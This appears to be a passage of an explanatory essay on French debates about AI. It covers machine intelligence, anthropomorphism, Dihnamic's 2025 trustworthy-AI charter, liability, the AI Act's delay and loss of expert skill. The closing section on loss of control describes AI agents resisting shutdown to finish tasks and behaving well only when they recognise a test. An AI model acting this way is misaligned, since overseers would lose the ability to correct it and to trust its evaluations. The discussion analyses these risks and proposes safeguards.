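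Their warning that AI is always fallible has lasted better. They reason that a learning system will always meet exceptions and unexpected situations. The warning is good advice for anything used in the open world, but too strong as a universal law. Chraibi Kaadoud's network was a counterexample, though it only had to learn a small, fixed grammar and met nothing unexpected.

In *L'IA, entre fascination et rejet*, Alexandre and Comte (2021) dispute the fear that an AI could seize control of humanity, calling it a belief that reflects what we project onto technology more than what technology can do. One of their reasons is that AI succeeds only in particular fields, which is no longer true. Another comes from the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who argues that talk of a super-AI draws attention away from the economic interests of the big technology companies. He may be right, but a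 company can profit from a fear that is also justified. Whether an AI could escape human control depends on what the systems can do and how well people can restrain them.

Their self-driving car example is better. Public debate focused on whether the car should save its passengers or a child in the road, and people spent less time asking whether they wanted such cars at all. Alexandre and Comte described the cars as still experimental. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several cities, which makes it more pressing to ask whether people want them.

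According to both articles, machines lack intelligence. Alexandre and Comte argue that a machine does without intelligence what people used to do with it, citing fast arithmetic, chess and translation. Each time a machine masters a task, people revise their idea of what intelligence is. This habit is real, but the argument is flawed because, if a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it, no achievement could show that a machine was intelligent.

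Laurent Simon takes a different view in a 2026 interview for the newsletter of LaBRI, the Bordeaux computer science laboratory with which Chraibi Kaadoud was affiliated in 2019. He says AI is at least partly intelligent, provided that people stop defining intelligence as something human. Once people can measure success at a task precisely, he says, they can build an AI that does it as well as humans or better. He adds that well-defined tasks don't cover every aspect of intelligence, and that humans are still far ahead on the rest.

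Chraibi Kaadoud's vocabulary is closer to Simon's than to her Inria colleagues'. She writes about the "knowledge" a network acquires and its "implicit representation" of rules, and uses an experiment to show what she means by these terms. Neither term implies that the network is conscious or understands grammar as a person does.

### Why people see minds in machines

Alexandre and Comte say that a humanoid robot is a puppet with a computer inside, and that looking like us makes it no more intelligent than a statue. In *Anthropomorphisme*, Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues draw mainly on the psychologist Nicholas Epley to explain why people still attribute human qualities to such robots.

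In Epley's theory, anthropomorphism has one cognitive cause and two motives. When something is surprising or hard to explain, people draw on what they know best, which is other people. They also want to predict and influence what is around them, and treating a thing as if it had intentions can help. Finally, they want company, so loneliness makes them more likely to see a mind in a pet, a god or a machine.

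The habit can mislead us even about close relatives such as chimpanzees. One of their expressions looks very much like a human smile but is a sign of fear. The same kind of mistake is easier to make with language models, because developers train them on human writing to produce text like ours and, unlike puppets, they respond to what we say.

Seeing intentions in a machine isn't always a mistake. In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chess program is hard to predict from its design or from the laws of physics. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and ask what a good player would do. He called this the intentional stance. A player can use it to anticipate the program's next capture without believing that the program feels anything.

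Nahon and colleagues accept that this can be useful, but they think knowledge of how AI systems work still rules out real intentions and emotions, because nothing in the systems' structure justifies attributing them. Their argument doesn't support so firm a conclusion, since they concede that designers can't explain the behaviour of the most advanced systems from the design. Asking for strong evidence before crediting a chatbot with emotions is reasonable, but a lack of evidence doesn't rule them out in a system that people only partly understand.

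They warn that, whether or not this is settled, people who think a machine deliberates may treat its recommendation as the product of careful, error-free reasoning and so feel less need to check it. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's decision more weight than a person's, adds to the risk.

Epley's theory also suggests a limit to what popular articles can do about this. Explaining how a chatbot produces sentences gives readers a better way to understand it than human psychology, but it doesn't help those who talk to the chatbot because they are lonely.

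## Trustworthy and responsible AI in France

Chraibi Kaadoud worked on two questions at Dihnamic, the innovation hub in Nouvelle-Aquitaine: how far people who understand a chatbot should rely on it, and who is responsible when an AI system that a company has bought makes mistakes. In 2025 she set out her views in a charter for companies and public authorities, and in an analysis of the hub's work that she wrote with Chrystelle Chardron of Bordeaux INP, an engineering institute.

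### Trust and trustworthiness

"Ethical", "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Ethical AI respects people's rights and interests. A system that records how long each worker spends in the toilet may be accurate and secure, but it isn't ethical. Responsible AI concerns whether the people who build, sell and use a system take care and answer for the results. A company can use a good system irresponsibly by letting nobody check its output.

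Trustworthy AI, or *IA de confiance*, is the broadest label. *Premiers pas vers l’IA de Confiance*, a guide from the French AI association Hub France IA, presents it as a mixture of technical, legal and ethical matters. The association also links it to strategic autonomy from the world's technology powers, which is a separate, political goal. Being French does not make a model less prone to mistakes, though its supplier may be easier to take to court.

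Trust is an attitude, and people can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Suppose an AI camera in a factory sorts metal parts into sound and defective and is right 95% of the time, while an experienced inspector is right 90% of the time. If she accepts all the camera's results, the factory gets 95% accuracy. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, the factory gets 90%, the same as without the camera. She can beat 95% only if she has some idea which parts the camera gets wrong, and without that information, telling her to trust AI more, or to trust it less, is poor advice.

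Dihnamic's *Charte IA digne de confiance* (2025) describes trust in AI and ethical AI as "emergent properties" of a system in its professional setting, tied to a level of risk. For example, the same camera might be trustworthy enough to inspect garden chairs but not brake parts. According to the charter, technical methods alone can't produce the right level of trust. This seems correct, but it makes trustworthiness harder to certify, because an auditor has to examine the workplace as well as the model.

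### The charter's eight recommendations

In *Charte IA digne de confiance*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Alexandre and Barbier set out to reconcile the law's requirements with what companies can manage day to day. Seven experts advised on the charter, including Barbier and Alexandre. Six came from research or higher education, and the seventh was the head of AI at Thales Avionics, which has far more engineers than a small manufacturer. Dihnamic also drew on exchanges with more than 200 companies and partners in the region.

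| Recommendation | Examples of what an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Human action and control | Decide how much to delegate to the system, choose the points where a person checks it, and plan how to take back control after a failure |
| Technical robustness and security | List weak points, test the system throughout its life, and set thresholds that show when it has reached its limits |
| Privacy and data governance | Follow data protection law, obtain consent, and trace data from collection to use |
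| Transparency | Keep a current record of the system's design, performance and limits, and fit explanations to their audience |
| Social and environmental well-being | Measure the system's carbon footprint and reduce risks to users' thinking and mental health |
| Non-discrimination, fairness and diversity | Look for statistical bias in the data and make teams aware of their own cognitive biases |
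| Responsibility | Appoint a "model owner" and define when each party is liable |
| Dignity | Check the system against fundamental rights and teach employees what it can and can't do |

The first seven match the seven requirements in the European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines, which the charter lists as a resource. The charter adds dignity, which covers people's physical and mental integrity, sense of identity and basic needs. Much of this overlaps with the fundamental rights already included under the heading of human control, so the charter's practical steps are more original than its headings.

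Some of those steps are practical even for a small firm, which can write down a system's known limits in an afternoon. The charter also recommends documenting any trade-off between performance and transparency, so a firm that chose a black box would have to say what it gained.

Other steps ask too much. Under robustness, the charter recommends tests throughout a system's life to make sure that the risk of drift is "impossible". Drift means that a system's behaviour gradually changes or that its results get worse as conditions change, and no amount of testing can rule it out. Suppose a system fails three times in every 1,000 uses. Its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a fault is

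0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. A perfect score on 1,000 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 mistakes a day in a factory that inspects 10,000 parts. The charter's separate advice to set a tolerated level of error is much more sensible.

The advice on explanations is close to Chraibi Kaadoud's research. Companies should adapt explanations to the people who need them and regularly check whether those people find them acceptable and understandable. An acceptable explanation can still be false, as in the refused loan example, so companies should also test explanations against the system's behaviour.

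### Who answers for a system

Suppose the factory's camera passes a cracked part, which later breaks and injures someone. The supplier trained the camera on well-lit photographs, but the factory then changed its lamps. The operator saw a warning but was behind on a schedule set by a manager. Each of them can plausibly blame another.

Dihnamic recommends that the company define in advance what would make each party responsible, including the designer, developer, supplier, host, other subcontractors and end user. It also recommends appointing a model owner, who is responsible for the system once it is in use.

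Appointing an owner is a good idea, because people usually leave a shared problem for someone else to fix. But the charter doesn't specify the owner's powers. An owner who can't stop the production line or pay for new tests will mostly just take the blame afterwards. An agreement among companies also doesn't bind the injured person, who can still go to court.

Laurent Simon, one of the seven advisers, thought in 2023 that the question of responsibility "remains unanswered". In LaBRI's *Interview in La Tribune (Sud-Ouest Edition)* (2023), he recommended limiting generative AI to uses without real consequences or putting people in charge of checking it. The charter goes further on how a company should organise responsibility internally, but liability between a company and the public is for legislators and judges to decide.

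Human supervision can also fail. Vuarin and Steyer (2025), in *La résilience organisationnelle face à l'intelligence artificielle*, examine a fatal accident involving a self-driving car and the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which high-frequency trading fuelled. In both cases, having a person in the loop didn't produce the vigilance needed to complement the machine's calculations. Vuarin and Steyer recommend building doubt into the interface between people and machines. The factory's camera could, for example, show "unlike the parts I was trained on" beside a doubtful verdict. Two cases can't establish how often supervision fails, but they show that having a human supervisor isn't a sufficient safeguard.

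Employees have a smaller role in the charter. Employers should tell them what a system can do and obtain their consent to automation and its purpose. Consent gives employees little protection if they could lose their jobs for refusing. A right to report errors, to which the model owner must reply, would probably protect them better. It would also suit Chraibi Kaadoud's wider aim, which IPIE describes as letting everyone take an active part in their digital environment.

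### The AI Act and its delay

The charter is voluntary, but the AI Act, the EU's regulation of AI, is legally binding. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties it imposes depend on the risk a system poses. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, explains that compliance is gradual and that the Act covers private and public organisations throughout the chain of supply and use.

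High-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, matter most for Dihnamic's clients. The provider of such software must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer that uses it must follow the instructions and assign oversight to someone competent. Following the charter's advice on records and human control therefore helps a company prepare for these obligations.

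An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has given companies longer to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). When Dihnamic published the charter in April 2025, most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026.

The delay has weakened one argument for the charter, since a busy manager can now reasonably put off the paperwork. The practical reasons for following the advice haven't changed. Data protection and employment law still apply, and a team can more easily record why it chose its training data when it makes the choice than reconstruct the reasons two years later.

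### Human and artificial expertise

In *Vers une IA digne de confiance dans l'expertise humaine et organisationnelle*, Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron (2025) use Dihnamic's experience to study how AI changes experts' work. They distinguish data scientists, engineers who know the trade, operators, and regulation specialists, and examine each group's position on AI.

In the factory, the data scientist knows how often the camera was wrong on test photographs. The engineer knows which cracks are dangerous. The operator has noticed that metal from one supplier shines differently, and the regulatory specialist knows which records the law requires. The company needs all of this knowledge to judge whether the camera is trustworthy, so it can't rely on the data scientist alone.

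Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron worry about the emergence of an "artificial expertise" that seems to replace human expertise. This could plausibly happen if the camera decides on 95 of every 100 parts and sends the inspector the other five. A new inspector would then need twenty times as long to see as many parts as her predecessor did, and the parts she saw would be unrepresentative. After some years, the company may have nobody who can tell when the camera is wrong, though human control depends on having such a person.

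The loss can also be worth accepting. Few people want to go back to doing payroll by hand, and a system that detects cracks better than any inspector will prevent injuries. Chraibi Kaadoud's doctoral work on implicit knowledge suggests that AI can even preserve expertise, by capturing some of what a technician knows before she retires. The danger is greatest where a system is good enough to replace experts' daily practice but experts must still handle the cases it gets wrong.

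The charter only partly deals with this problem. It recommends reducing risks to users' cognitive functions and training staff in subjects such as cybersecurity and explainability, but it doesn't recommend that inspectors keep practising inspection. A factory could have them judge a random sample of parts each week before seeing the camera's result, which would maintain their skill and measure the camera's errors.

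In presenting the charter, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues say that human and managerial problems are as critical as technical ones, and that companies need a strategy for managing change, including internal resistance. Resistance can come from fear of a new tool or from an operator's correct belief that the tool doesn't work, so a manager who treats every objection as an attitude problem will miss the useful ones.

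The evidence for these claims comes from Dihnamic's work with manufacturers and local authorities since 2022, along with qualitative analysis and expert advice. This experience is good for finding obstacles, because advisers see companies run into them, but it is weak evidence that the recommendations work. The charter has no figures on how many organisations adopted it or whether their systems then caused fewer problems. Dihnamic's partners also sell or provide services for each recommendation, so they have an interest in finding that companies need help. A comparison with similar firms that never used the charter would be much more convincing.

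### What trust requires elsewhere

Confiance.ai, a French programme that brought together large industrial groups and research institutes, treated trust as an engineering problem. In *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*, the programme's former president, Mangeant (2025), classifies uses by how critical they are and how much autonomy the system has. His examples range from handling customer reviews to flying an aircraft without a pilot. A firm with 40 employees probably can't afford specialised tests for each component, as an aircraft manufacturer can. Dihnamic lists the programme's white paper among its sources, and the charter is in part a simpler version of this approach for organisations without a safety department.

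In medicine, a transparent model may not be enough. Lacroux discusses AI systems that predict whether a cancer will return. A doctor who doesn't know why the system recommends a treatment may struggle to justify it to the patient or to colleagues. But she also has to interpret the prediction for each patient. If the risk of recurrence is 30% and chemotherapy would reduce it to 20%, she could understand every step behind those numbers and still not know whether a frail patient should accept months of side effects for a ten-point reduction. The charter's recommendations on human control matter more for that decision than those on transparency.

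People in the cultural industries want explanations for other reasons. In *Transparence et explicabilité de l'IA*, Da Silva and Farchy (2026) consider AI that predicts future hits, recommends works to audiences and changes how artists create. They discuss creators' control over the tools and the use of errors as a source of creation. A musician may welcome the kind of error that a factory would treat as a defect. A songwriter whose work is never recommended needs to know how the platform ranks songs before she can challenge the ranking. Da Silva and Farchy therefore also treat transparency as a way to hold people to account and to regulate.

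These cases support Dihnamic's view that trust depends on the setting. They also suggest that a single charter is less useful outside manufacturing, since "appropriate explanations" is vague until someone specifies who needs them and for what decision.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for example because it works around their attempts. One criticism of official French thinking is that it neglects this risk. It is unconfirmed who made this criticism, but the argument is presumably that rules about bias, records and explanations assume people remain in charge, and a sufficiently capable system could make that assumption false.

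Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* examined the French press and social media from 2012 to 2022. It found that digital companies and government narratives had a strong influence, although other groups offered competing views. This fits the idea that official and commercial priorities shape the debate, but it doesn't show that loss of control received too little attention. The study period also ended just as ChatGPT appeared.

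The charter, Chraibi Kaadoud's most detailed known guidance on responsible AI, doesn't discuss the risk. It does recommend a procedure for taking back control of a system and emergency access for correcting it. These measures suit a machine that breaks down. But an AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks by itself, has a reason to avoid shutdown if it pursues its task single-mindedly, because almost any task is harder to finish after being switched off. If the agent can also recognise a test, it may behave well only during tests.

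There is a good case for the charter's emphasis. A manufacturer in Nouvelle-Aquitaine can check a hiring model for bias this month, and applicants will benefit. The manufacturer can't redesign the most advanced models, and a long warning about them might distract it from a faulty camera on its production line. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also mentions unintended problems of control, and the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

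The argument for worrying about loss of control is that the damage could be severe and lasting. A company can correct a biased hiring model and compensate the people it rejected, but an error that removes people's ability to make corrections may be permanent. Waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. This argument justifies serious public spending on preventing loss of control, even if it is fairly unlikely.

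The omission is therefore defensible in a guide for small manufacturers but would be a serious fault in a national AI policy. It is becoming harder to defend even in the guide, because small companies can now buy agents built on the most advanced models. Dihnamic could briefly recommend that these companies give an agent access only to the files and machines it needs, require a person's approval for irreversible actions, and keep the off switch and the activity log where the agent can't change them.
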